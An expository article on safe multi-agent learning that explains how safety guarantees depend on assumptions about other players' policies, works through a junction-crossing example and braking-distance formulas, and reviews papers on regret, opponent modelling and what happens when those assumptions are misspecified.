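# Assumptions about other players' policies in safe multi-agent learning, and what happens when they are wrong

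## How a safety guarantee depends on what other players may do

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that improve through experience while other agents act in the same environment. Examples include an automated car merging between human drivers and a program bidding against other programs. The outcome for such an agent depends partly on people or software that its designer does not control. Safe multi-agent learning also requires the agent to meet some guarantee about loss or harm, either during learning or afterwards.

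Designers can rarely guarantee safety regardless of what the other players do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by traffic on a highway. The car cannot ensure that no other car will hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations altogether is to stay in the parking lot. A guarantee therefore usually rests on a policy assumption, a statement of which policies the other players may follow. "Other players" here means every agent whose behaviour the designer does not choose, whether hostile, friendly or indifferent. Much of the literature calls them "opponents", which *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) explicitly uses as a neutral term. Misspecification is a mismatch between the policy assumption and what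 these players actually do.

### Policies, games and a junction

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after each possible history. Game theorists call it a strategy. "Wait if a driver forced through yesterday, otherwise cross" is a policy. Under a stationary policy, the agent draws its action from the same distribution every round, whatever has happened before, like a driver who forces through one time in twenty. Usage varies, however. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) counts tit-for-tat as stationary because the rule never changes, although it copies the other player's last move.

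Suppose an automated car reaches an unmarked junction at the same moment as another driver. The car can cross or wait, and the driver can yield or force through. The car's payoffs are these, with −10 standing for a collision:

| | Driver yields | Driver forces through |
|---|---|---|
| Car crosses | 1 | −10 |
| Car waits | 0 | 0 |

If the same two commuters meet here every morning and remember what happened, they are playing a repeated game. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, adds a state that the players' actions can change and that affects later payoffs. At the junction, the state might include the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that a Markov game with a single state is a repeated game. A Markov game with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement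 learning (learning from rewards by trial and error).

A best response is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the other players. For example, the best response to a driver who always yields is to cross. Finding a best response requires knowing what the other players do. The security value is the most an agent can guarantee itself in expectation whatever the others do, so finding it does not require that knowledge. At the junction the security value is 0, which a car can guarantee by waiting. If it crosses with probability p > 0, its expected payoff against a driver who always forces through is −10p.

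An agent may earn more than its security value without being able to guarantee the excess. Garrido-Merchán works through a small two-player zero-sum Markov game whose value to the first player is 4.74. One policy earns that player 6.71 against one particular opponent. The extra 1.97 depends on this opponent playing badly, so past returns against it would overstate what the policy can guarantee.

In the junction example, the designer can assume a limit on q, the probability that the driver forces through. Crossing earns an average of (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q. This falls as q rises, so the worst allowed driver is the one with the highest q. If the designer assumes that q is at most 0.05, crossing guarantees an average of 0.45. Without an assumption, q could be 1, and only waiting is safe. The choice changes from crossing to waiting when the assumed limit passes 1/11, or about 0.091.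 A designer who sets the limit at 0.09 crosses, with a guaranteed average of 0.01, while one who sets it at 0.10 waits.

The limit has to hold at each meeting, whatever happened at earlier ones. A limit on the driver's overall rate is not enough. Suppose the car crosses only on alternate mornings and the driver notices the pattern. A driver who forces through on 5 per cent of all mornings can save all of these for mornings when the car crosses. The rate on those mornings is then 10 per cent, and crossing loses 0.1 on average.

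### The form of the guarantee

Guarantees in this field differ in detail, but most fit one general form. Write π for the agent's policy, σ for a combination of the other players' policies, and Π for the allowed set, meaning a policy assumption written as a set with nothing stated about which members are likelier. Let C be the safety cost that results, such as a count of collisions, and d its limit. Then:

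for every σ in Π, Pr[C(π, σ) ≤ d] ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee is that, whichever allowed policies the other players follow, the safety cost stays below its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability that the designer tolerates.

Because "for every σ" stands outside the probability, δ covers chance within the interaction, such as random actions, a slippery road or an unlucky sample of training data. It does not include the probability that the other players' policies are outside Π. A guarantee can therefore have a δ of one in a thousand even if the assumption about the other players often fails.

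*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that keep a separate expected safety score at or above a limit against every policy in an adversary set. Its example is a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke a driver to block and hesitation may prompt others to accelerate and close the gap. The algorithm learns the dynamics during training, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's error bars contain the true dynamics. The safety score can fall below the limit during training, but the paper proves that the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so the average shortfall tends to zero.

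The general form is also a conditional statement. If σ lies in Π, the bound follows. If it does not, nothing follows, neither safety nor harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unusually plain about this. They calculate the gap that a rear car must keep in order never to hit the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

(or zero, if this is negative). Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b<sub>r</sub> is its minimum braking rate afterwards. The last term depends on an assumption about the front car's policy, that it never brakes harder than b<sub>f</sub>.

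Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of one second, a = 2, b<sub>r</sub> = 4 and b<sub>f</sub> = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 56.5 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner. The rear car now needs 61.5 metres, so if it has kept only 56.5, the two collide in the worst case. In the paper's words, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". Letting b<sub>f</sub> go to infinity would remove the assumption, but the rear car would then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and keep 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because normal traffic could not flow, and they want regulators to settle a reasonable value. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) likewise argues that assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other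 road users spare automated vehicles in general from unnecessary constraints.

### The physical world and the agent's objective

The policy assumption is only one premise of a guarantee. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) separates assumptions about the other agents, for example whether they randomise or change their behaviour over time, from assumptions about the environment, such as whether its state is fully visible. The agent's own objective is separate from both. Ganguly and colleagues use different notation for each of these. An unknown function f gives the next state from the current state and both sides' actions, the adversary's policy chooses the adversary's action, and the reward and the safety score are separate, known functions.

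A guarantee can fail even when its policy assumption is true, if another part of the model is wrong. Suppose the driver at the junction forces through exactly 5 per cent of the time, as the assumption allows, but the designer has not accounted for a wet road, on which a driver who brakes to yield still slides into the junction 5 per cent of the time. Collisions then occur in 9.75 per cent of crossings (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), and crossing earns about −0.07 on average. The payoffs can also be wrong. If the road is dry but a collision loses 100 rather than 10, crossing earns 1 − 101q on average, which is −4.05 at q = 0.05, and it stops being the better choice once q exceeds about 0.01.

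In practice, it is easy to treat other players as part of the environment without noticing. Garrido-Merchán explains that if everyone else follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, averaging over their actions leaves the agent with an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is the best response to them. Researchers often run a single-agent algorithm on that basis without mentioning other players. The assumption about their policies is still implicit in the transition probabilities, and it is false whenever the others are also learning, because those probabilities then change from one episode to the next. Garrido-Merchán calls this "a failure of the modelling assumption rather than a difficulty of implementation".

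### Three promises called safety

The word "safety" is also ambiguous. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". These goals can conflict, and multi-agent work uses "safety" for at least three such guarantees.

One kind of safety guarantee is a minimum average payoff. Powers and colleagues call an algorithm safe if its average payoff against any opponent is at least the security value minus a small ε. They take the term from the game theorists Fudenberg and Levine, who in 1995 required a learning rule to guarantee at least the minimax payoff.

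Engineers more often treat safety as a constraint, such as no collisions, that they state separately from reward. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) adds a cost function and a cost budget for each episode to a Markov game. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), every expected cost must stay within its limit. A constraint can also require the agent to stay in a safe set of states with a stated probability, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cost. A policy can meet a budget of 1 on average while exceeding it in half of its episodes, if those episodes cost 2 and the rest cost 0.

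The remaining guarantee is near-best performance, meaning the agent earns almost as much as it would with a best response to the players it actually meets. It comes up in discussions of safety because papers often prove it alongside a floor, but an agent can meet this guarantee and still do a good deal of damage.

The junction example shows how the three differ. With q at 0.05, a car that always crosses averages 0.45, which is well above the floor of 0 and the best any policy can do. But it collides on average five times per hundred crossings, so a rule that permits at most one would forbid this policy. A car that always waits satisfies both the rule and the floor, but averages 0.45 less.

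The guarantees also differ in how hard they are to achieve. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, study a learner that sees only its own losses and the next state, never its opponent's actions, while the opponent may switch policies every episode. Over K episodes, their algorithm's total excess loss above the game's minimax value grows only in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average excess shrinks towards zero against any opponent. The method is not yet computationally efficient. Earlier work had shown that matching the best single policy in hindsight in this setting requires a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that this stronger guarantee remains statistically intractable even if the learner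 sees the opponent's actions and the opponent picks from a limited number of policies. It becomes feasible when the learner can see those policies themselves, provided that either the opponent's class of policies or the class the learner competes with is small enough.

### Why assume anything

A cautious designer might give up on the allowed set and settle for the security value, but at the junction that produces a car that never crosses. Powers and colleagues describe the general difficulty: "One cannot learn effectively against arbitrarily complex and strange opponents". If the other players can act differently after every possible history, their past actions may not help the agent predict what they do next. The agent therefore has to make an informed guess about whom it faces and protect itself in case the guess is wrong. Powers and colleagues' criterion reflects this by requiring near-best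 play against a target class of opponents and a guaranteed minimum payoff against everyone else.

They give an example from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. One possible opponent cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. Against this opponent, the agent does best by always cooperating, which earns 3 a round. Another possible opponent cooperates until the agent *cooperates* once, and then defects forever. Against this one, the agent does best by always defecting, which earns 5 a round. The agent has to make its first move before it has learned anything about its opponent, and either move will make one of these opponents defect forever, leaving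 the agent with at most 1 a round from then on.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove formal versions of this remark in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*. They measure policy regret, the difference between the reward the learner received and the reward it would have received by following the best fixed policy from the start, with the opponent reacting to that policy. For any learner, they construct a game and an opponent with unlimited memory that make regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode does not shrink to zero. Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough. Even an opponent that ignores the learner can make learning take exponentially many episodes if it may change its behaviour arbitrarily from one episode to the next. If the opponent must respond by a fixed rule, the problem is still intractable when the learner has exponentially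 many policies to try. Regret falls to the order of √T over T episodes only when they also require the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies.

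## Writing the assumption as a set of allowed policies

An allowed set gives no probabilities for its members, so an agent that relies on one prepares for the worst of them. Write U(π, σ) for the agent's expected payoff when it follows π and the others follow σ. In worst-case planning, the agent finds, for each policy it could follow, the allowed σ that hurts it most, and then picks the policy whose worst case is best. The payoff it can guarantee this way is

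$$V(\Pi)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma\in\Pi}\;U(\pi,\sigma).$$

If Π contains a single policy, V(Π) is the payoff of a best response to it. If Π contains every policy, V(Π) is the security value. All other sets fall between these two, and enlarging a set can never raise the guarantee. Suppose Π′ contains everything in Π and perhaps more. Then:

- for every π, the minimum of U(π, σ) over Π′ is at most the minimum over Π, because Π′ offers the same candidates and possibly worse ones;
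- the inequality survives when the agent picks its best π on each side, so V(Π′) ≤ V(Π).

The designer therefore has to choose between a stronger guarantee and one that covers more cases. At the junction, raising the assumed limit on how often a driver forces through lowers the car's guaranteed average payoff until it reaches 0 at a limit of 1/11. Raising the limit further doesn't lower the guarantee, because the car is already waiting. Adding a driver who tosses a coin at the start to choose between two allowed policies doesn't lower it either, because the car's expected payoff is then the average of its expected payoffs against those two policies, and neither is below the guarantee.

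The argument is about the guarantee, and actual results can be quite different. If the designer allows for a limit of 0.10, the car waits. If the real driver forces through only 2 per cent of the time, the waiting car gets 0.78 less each morning than it could. When there is a separate safety constraint, a large set may not just lower the payoff but leave the agent with no acceptable policy, as with the car surrounded by highway traffic.

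Designers can define the set by restricting the structure of the other players' policies, listing particular policies, or assuming something about what the other players want.

### Restricting structure

The narrowest structural assumption in common use is that the other players are stationary. At the junction, one number completely describes a stationary driver. A driver with finite memory may react to the car's last m moves. There are 2<sup>m</sup> such histories, and a driver who never randomises picks one of two actions after each, so the set holds 4 policies for m = 1, 256 for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5. The driver can also be modelled as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, each with its own action and a rule for moving to the next state. A driver who forces through at every second crossing needs only two internal states, but remembering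 a fixed number of mornings is not enough, because the car may wait for any length of time between crossings. Structural limits can also be physical, such as a limit on how hard the car in front brakes.

None of these restrictions on memory improves worst-case planning much by itself. The set of all stationary drivers includes one who always forces through, so V is still 0. The restrictions are useful because they make past behaviour informative. A car that faces a stationary driver can estimate q and approach the best response to that driver.

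When the other player reacts to the learner, which policy is "best" depends on whether the comparison accounts for those reactions. The usual measure, external regret, is how much more the learner would have earned with the best fixed policy if the other player's recorded behaviour had stayed the same. Suppose a driver yields if the car crossed yesterday and forces through otherwise. A car that waits for 100 mornings meets a driver forcing through each time. Its external regret is zero, because crossing against those recorded moves would have lost 10 each morning. But a car that had always crossed would have lost 10 on the first morning and earned 1 on each of the other 99, for a total of 89.

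Policy regret counts those 89 points. In the version that Nguyen-Tang and Arora use for Markov games, the opponent has a response rule f<sub>t</sub> for each episode t, which turns the learner's policies so far, including the current one, into a policy for the opponent. With V now standing for the learner's expected reward in one episode, policy regret after T episodes is

$$\mathrm{PR}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi_t,f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)\big)\Big].$$

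The first term lets the opponent respond to a learner that had followed π all along.

By this benchmark, an opponent that ignores the learner but switches policies freely between episodes is hard to learn against, even if it has only a small set of L policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that policy regret can be of order √(T(SA/L)<sup>L</sup>), where A is the number of actions the learner has and S sets the number of states. If S, L and the episode length are all 20 and the learner has two actions, it needs on the order of a million episodes before its average regret can become small.

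An obvious fix is to forbid the switching. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent stationary if its response rule stays the same from episode to episode. This is looser than requiring a fixed distribution over actions, because the opponent may still react to what the learner does. If the opponent has no memory, the problem becomes a single-agent one. But even if it reacts only to the learner's current policy, regret can be as large as the smaller of T and the number of policies the learner could try. With two actions, five states and episodes of four steps, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, deterministic policies. The learner has to try them all, because the opponent may respond in completely different ways to two policies that differ in a single state.

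Nguyen-Tang and Arora's remedy is to assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, which they formalise as consistency. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, the opponent must also respond to both in the same way there. In the small example, if the opponent reacts to the current policy, the learner then has only 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 responses to estimate, instead of a million policies to try. If the opponent has a longer memory of m episodes, the learner has to know an upper limit on m. It plays each exploratory policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent no longer remembers earlier policies when data collection starts. These algorithms are efficient in their use of data but not in computation, because some of their steps search through the learner's whole policy set, which is exponentially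 large.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora also analyze what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. If the opponent's responses are consistent only up to a tolerance ζ, measured on the logarithm of its action probabilities, regret gains a term of order Tζ. The average regret then levels off at around ζ instead of vanishing, so a small error weakens the guarantee but doesn't void it.

Consistency fits an opponent who reacts to each situation separately better than one who plans ahead. A driver approaching a junction chooses a speed now based on what another car will do a second later. If two policies for that car are identical now but differ a second later, a sensible driver would respond to them differently now, which consistency forbids. Consistency has been defended as natural for self-interested opponents, who gain nothing by responding arbitrarily, but that defence seems too quick given this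 example.

A limit on the opponent's memory can also change what the agent needs to remember. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members randomise separately, without a shared coin or private channel. In the paper's example, two teammates and an opponent each choose *a* or *b*, and the team wins only if all three choices match. One teammate can also postpone the decision, and everyone then sees what the opponent chose in that round.

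If the team uses no memory, its best plan is for both members to choose at random with equal probability, and they both match the opponent a quarter of the time. If the opponent is restricted to memoryless play, choosing *a* with the same probability p every round, the team can postpone once, watch, and then both copy the opponent's last move. They win with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2, because the move they both saw gives them the shared randomness they lacked. Waiting longer helps against an opponent that favours one action. At p = 0.8, copying one observation wins 68 per cent of the time, while a team that has watched long enough to know which action is more common wins close to 80 per cent.

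Brice and colleagues prove that, against opponents with unlimited memory, the team never needs memory to beat a given threshold, so its guarantee in this game falls back to 1/4. Enlarging the allowed set has halved V, as the monotonicity argument permits. The plan that earned 1/2 is also a bad one to keep, because an opponent that remembers its own last move can play the other action next, and the copying team then loses every time.

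### Naming policies

Instead of describing a class, a designer can list the particular policies that the agent must withstand. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, do this for two-player games in which only one player can act in any given state, though the same player may move several times in a row. Their method starts from Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each simulated move, the algorithm shifts this estimate towards

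$$r \pm \max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. The sign is plus if the same player moves next and minus if the turn passes, because one player's gain is the other's loss. If every action in every state comes up often enough, the estimates for a deterministic game of finite length become exact after finitely many updates. Each player's greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q, then achieves that player's security value.

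In large games, training never runs until Q converges, and stopping early is more dangerous with two players than with one. A single agent can stop once its estimates are stable in the states its policy visits. The policy may not be the best, but Q correctly predicts its return. With an opponent, stable estimates in those states are little assurance, because the opponent may steer play into states that training never reached. The final Q then overstates what the policy can guarantee.

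Anderson and colleagues respond with what they call opponent-informed exploration:

1. The designer chooses a protection set for each side, containing the policies that the other side's learned policy must withstand. These will typically be heuristics that expert players have developed.
2. The algorithm simulates complete games, rotating through the pairings. In some, a protected policy for one side plays the current greedy policy for the other. In the rest, the two greedy policies play each other.
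3. After each game, the algorithm updates Q for every move played, which may change both greedy policies and so lead the next games somewhere new.
4. Training may stop only when the set of visited states has stopped growing and Q has stopped changing. In games with chance moves, Q has to change by less than a small tolerance.

The guarantee depends on the stopping condition. If none of the listed opponents can take play out of the visited states, and Q satisfies its defining equation there, then the value of Q at the start is a lower bound on what the learned policy earns against each of them. In the notation above, the allowed set is the list plus the opponent's own greedy policy. Anderson and colleagues write that the result "neither guarantees protection against all policies" nor rules out a policy that protects better.

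Anderson and colleagues tested the method on Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, in a scenario with about a billion states. Each side's protection set held 16 existing heuristics. Without protection, the policy learned for the red side earned less than its Q-value against some of the heuristics, while the blue side's policy happened to earn at least its Q-value against all 16. With protection, training met the stopping condition after about 500,000 games, or about 20 minutes at the reported 2.5 milliseconds per game, and neither side earned less than its Q-value. The protected policies were more conservative in longer training runs, which Anderson and colleagues attributed partly to exploration that concentrated on the heuristics. Adding some random exploration recovered part of the difference, but the algorithm must eventually switch it off, or the set of visited states keeps growing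 until it covers the whole game.

The test used the same 16 heuristics as the training. The experiment therefore confirms that the method meets the theorem's guarantee, but provides no evidence about how it performs against other opponents. Even a player who follows one of these heuristics for half the game and another for the rest has a new policy, which may reach positions that neither heuristic reached in training. In those positions, Q may still be zero, its starting value, for every action, and the "greedy" choice is then arbitrary.

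### Assuming aims

Sometimes a designer knows more about what the other players want than about how they will behave. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) consider a learner in a repeated game whose opponent has one of k possible payoff functions. The learner knows the k functions but not which one is the opponent's. It announces its learning algorithm at the start, and the opponent then chooses the sequence of actions that will earn it the most against that algorithm. The learner can maximize its average payoff over the k functions, given a probability for each, or it can plan for the worst case over the set by maximizing its payoff against the function that is worst for it.

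The members of this set depend on what the agent does, unlike those of a fixed list of policies. Suppose the driver at the junction loses 1 in time by yielding, 10 in a collision, and nothing by going first. Against a car that always crosses, this driver yields, and the car earns 1 every morning. Now suppose the car crosses only until a driver first forces through, and waits from then on. Over 100 mornings, the driver would lose 100 by yielding every time, but only 10 by causing one collision and going first after that. The same driver, with the same aims, therefore forces through. If the driver might instead be someone who does not mind collisions, the car's guarantee falls to 0, because that driver forces through whatever the car does.

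Learning algorithms are hard to search directly because each one specifies a response to every possible history. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider make the search manageable by describing an algorithm through its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of joint actions that an opponent can bring about against it. Each type of opponent picks its favourite item from the menu, so with k types the learner needs to design only k items, one for each type, such that each type prefers its own item to the others. Because an opponent can always repeat one mixture of actions forever, the menu must also contain, for each such mixture, the outcome of some reply by the learner.

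The difficulty of the design problem depends on whether the algorithm must also have low external regret against every opponent. If it must, a linear program finds the best algorithm in time polynomial in the numbers of actions and payoff functions. The learner offers the k items, and if an opponent chooses none of them, it stops relying on its assumption and switches to a fallback policy. Without the regret requirement, the general method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues takes exponential time when both the game and the list are large, and they prove that even checking whether a proposed set of items is feasible is NP-hard. For the worst-entry aim, however, they give an algorithm that takes polynomial time per round. It starts with an optimistic menu and makes the menu slightly more cautious each time it finds that it cannot deliver it.

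The regret requirement also offers some protection if the true payoff function is missing from the list. A learner with low external regret earns on average at least about its security value, because some fixed mixture of actions would have earned that much against any sequence of moves. This protection resembles the guarantees that combine a target class with a floor. The requirement rules out the car that always crosses, which would lose 10 a morning to the indifferent driver when waiting would have lost nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that low regret alone can still leave a learner open to exploitation. They cite earlier work showing that an auctioneer who knows that a bidder uses certain low-regret algorithms can extract the bidder's entire gain from the auction.

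### Two treatments of safety constraints

An allowed set can enter a safety constraint as well as a payoff. Ganguly and colleagues plan against an explicit adversary, and their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, has to deal with the fact that the behaviour that most reduces the agent's reward may differ from the behaviour that most endangers it. A driver who dawdles may cost a merging car the most time while posing little risk of a crash. The standard technique adds reward and safety together with a weight, which replaces two worst cases with one. RHC-UCRL subtracts a heavy penalty whenever the safety score falls short of its limit b and gives no credit for exceeding it:

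$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma\in\Pi}\Big[J_r(\pi,\sigma)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;b-J_u(\pi,\sigma)\big)\Big].$$

Here J<sub>r</sub> is expected reward, J<sub>u</sub> the expected safety score and λ the size of the penalty.

The allowed set includes adversaries of any degree of hostility, but an adversary's action must depend only on the current state, and small changes in the state may produce only small changes in the action. A driver who reacts to being cut off a minute ago is outside the set unless the state records the incident. Ganguly and colleagues also assume that the physical dynamics are smooth and that the learned model's error bars are reliable.

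During training, RHC-UCRL chooses the adversary's policy as well as the agent's. It picks the adversary that looks most damaging under a pessimistic reading of the model and runs the two policies together. The theorem bounds regret against the worst adversary in the set, but it bounds safety shortfalls only against the adversary that the algorithm selected in each episode. Usefully, a safe episode cannot cancel an unsafe one when the shortfalls are added up. The shortfall bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If that factor doubles with each step, it exceeds a million after 20 steps, so the average shortfall may take very long to become small even though it tends to zero.

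The experiments are much simpler than the lane merge that motivates the paper, and neither includes another agent with aims of its own. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart while the adversary disturbs the velocities of both. RHC-UCRL kept the cost, which is based on distance from the centre, below its limit of 30, while an earlier version without the constraint exceeded the limit from about the thousandth episode on. In the other, the agent holds a pendulum upright, and the unconstrained version earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe region throughout the evaluation.

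Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, study robots that share a space without communicating. Each robot must avoid states that are unsafe for it alone, such as low ground on Mars, and combinations of positions that are jointly unsafe, such as two rovers in the same spot. The paper assumes that each of the other robots mixes two standard ways of exploring, and describes its assumptions as mild. With some unknown probability, a robot optimistically favours actions that might turn out well. Otherwise it chooses at random, with a preference for actions of higher estimated value. Two more unknown numbers set how random each way of exploring is. The common ε-greedy rule, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, is a limiting case of this mixture.

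The robot fits these three numbers to each neighbour's observed behaviour and uses them to predict the neighbour's next move. It then considers only actions whose estimated chance of avoiding a jointly unsafe state is at least c. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest estimate. This is weaker than worst-case planning because, although the robot allows for uncertainty about rewards, it acts on the most likely setting of the three numbers rather than the most dangerous one the observations permit. In the experiments c was 0.7, so a robot that took three actions in a row with only this minimum chance would avoid an unsafe state throughout with a probability of only 0.34.

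The robot needs to know its neighbours' reward functions to predict what they will do, so Zhu and colleagues assume that all robots have the same one, which they call a strong assumption. They also assume that every robot can see all the others' states and actions and knows how actions change states. Under these assumptions, they prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and that, if the states the robot has visited meet certain conditions, its estimates of long-run value are accurate with high probability. They do not prove a bound on the probability of a collision.

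The evidence on joint safety therefore comes entirely from simulated experiments. In a rover test, one robot using the new algorithm shared a map of real Martian terrain with 19 ε-greedy learners that made no attempt to avoid collisions. It was safer than robots using any of the comparison methods. It also earned the most when the goal was to collect reward, but when the goal was exploration it visited slightly fewer new places than a planner that ignored other robots. In another test, two quadcopters had to carry an item without drifting too far apart. The pair with the new algorithm lasted longer before failing than the pair with a standard learner trained on penalties for unsafe states. The partner was again ε-greedy, so every neighbour in these tests belonged to the assumed class. The algorithm also looks only one step ahead, so it can enter a position from which a collision is unavoidable.

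## What happens when real behaviour lies outside the assumption

In the rover and quadcopter tests, the robots met only neighbours that behaved as assumed. Outside such tests, a designer can misjudge the other players in several ways, some much more dangerous than others.

### Four kinds of error

An allowed set is too narrow if it leaves out a policy that some real player follows. A designer who assumes that drivers force through at most 5 per cent of the time will send the car across the junction. If the driver forces through 20 per cent of the time, the guaranteed average of 0.45 no longer holds.

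A set is too wide if it contains policies that nobody follows. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give the example of a street lined with parked cars. A child might run out from behind any of them, but if drivers treated every parked car as hiding a child about to jump out, there would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". This error only lowers the agent's payoff. The guarantee still holds because the set still contains the real policy. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers, and a confused driver may do something that even a wide set does not contain.

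When the policy assumption assigns probabilities to policies, those probabilities can be wrong too. Suppose a designer believes that one driver in 100 always forces through and the rest always yield. The designer would expect crossing to earn 0.89 on average. If the real share is 20 in 100, crossing loses 1.2 on average, and any guarantee that relied on the believed share no longer holds. A worst-case guarantee over the same two kinds of driver still holds because it does not use the probabilities, but meeting it requires the car to wait. If the designer instead believes the share is 20 in 100 when it is really one in 100, the car waits and gives up an average of 0.89 a morning.

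Finally, a designer can know exactly how often each player takes each action and still be wrong about dependence, meaning how the players react to the agent or to one another. One example is the driver who forces through only on mornings when the car crosses. For another, suppose two drivers approach the junction from different sides, each forces through on 5 per cent of mornings, and the car can swerve around one of them but not both. If they act independently, both force through on 0.25 per cent of mornings. If they do it whenever their shared train is about to leave, both force through on 5 per cent of mornings, 20 times as often, though each driver's own record looks the same in either case.

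Strictly speaking, this last error is a case of a set that is too narrow, since the set leaves out the real combination of policies. It needs separate treatment because checks on each player's average behaviour will not detect it. Assuming independence can also make the car too cautious rather than unsafe, as it does if the two drivers watch each other and never force through on the same morning.

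### The cost of an error in one step

When a set is too narrow, the guarantee is void as stated, but the designer may still be able to limit the damage by asking how far the real behaviour is from the assumption. Let P be the assumed distribution over what the other players do in one step and Q the real one. The total variation distance between them, D(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If the agent's action is fixed, its payoff depends only on what the others do, and lies between some lowest value m and highest value M. The loss then has a simple limit:

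1. Changing P into Q takes probability away from some outcomes and adds the same total amount to others. That total is D(P, Q).
2. At worst, all of this probability moves from an outcome that pays M to one that pays m.
3. The expected payoff therefore changes by at most (M − m) × D(P, Q).

At the junction, crossing gives a payoff of 1 or −10, so the range is 11. If the designer assumes q = 0.05 but the driver forces through with probability 0.2, the distance is 0.15 and the bound is 11 × 0.15 = 1.65. The expected payoff falls by exactly this amount, from 0.45 to −1.2, because the driver has only two possible actions and all the misplaced probability must move from the best outcome to the worst. Waiting has a range of zero, so a mistake about the driver doesn't change its expected payoff.

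The same reasoning works for an allowed set of policies. If the real policy is within distance D of some member of the set, the agent still earns at least its guaranteed payoff minus (M − m) × D. The reasoning also works for safety constraints, because "the cost stays below its limit" is an event, and its probability can change by no more than D. If the guarantee failed with probability at most δ under the assumption, it now fails with probability at most δ + D. If δ is 0.001 and D is 0.02, the failure probability may be as high as 0.021, which is 21 times the intended limit.

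The bound can be much too pessimistic because the distance includes harmless differences as well as dangerous ones. Suppose the designer assumed that a driver would yield by flashing the headlights, but the driver always yields with a wave. The driver's policy is then at the maximum distance of 1 from the assumption, even though the car's payoff is unchanged.

### How small errors accumulate

Most agents act many times, and a small error at each step can become a large one over an interaction. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the real distribution is within 0.001 of the assumed one. The assumed and real interactions can then be paired so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 0.999. The chance that they agree for 1,000 steps is therefore at least 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that they differ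 somewhere can reach about 63 per cent. To keep the chance of a difference to 1 per cent, the designer would need an error of no more than about 0.00001 at each step.

How much a difference between real and assumed behaviour matters depends on whether its effects last. Suppose a car earns 1 point each morning when the other driver yields and 0 when there is a collision. The other driver is assumed never to force their way through, but does so with probability 0.001 each morning. If a garage repairs the car overnight after a collision, the owner loses 1 point on average over 1,000 mornings. If the first collision writes the car off, so that it earns nothing afterwards, the average loss is about 368 points, even though the error in the assumption at each step is the same.

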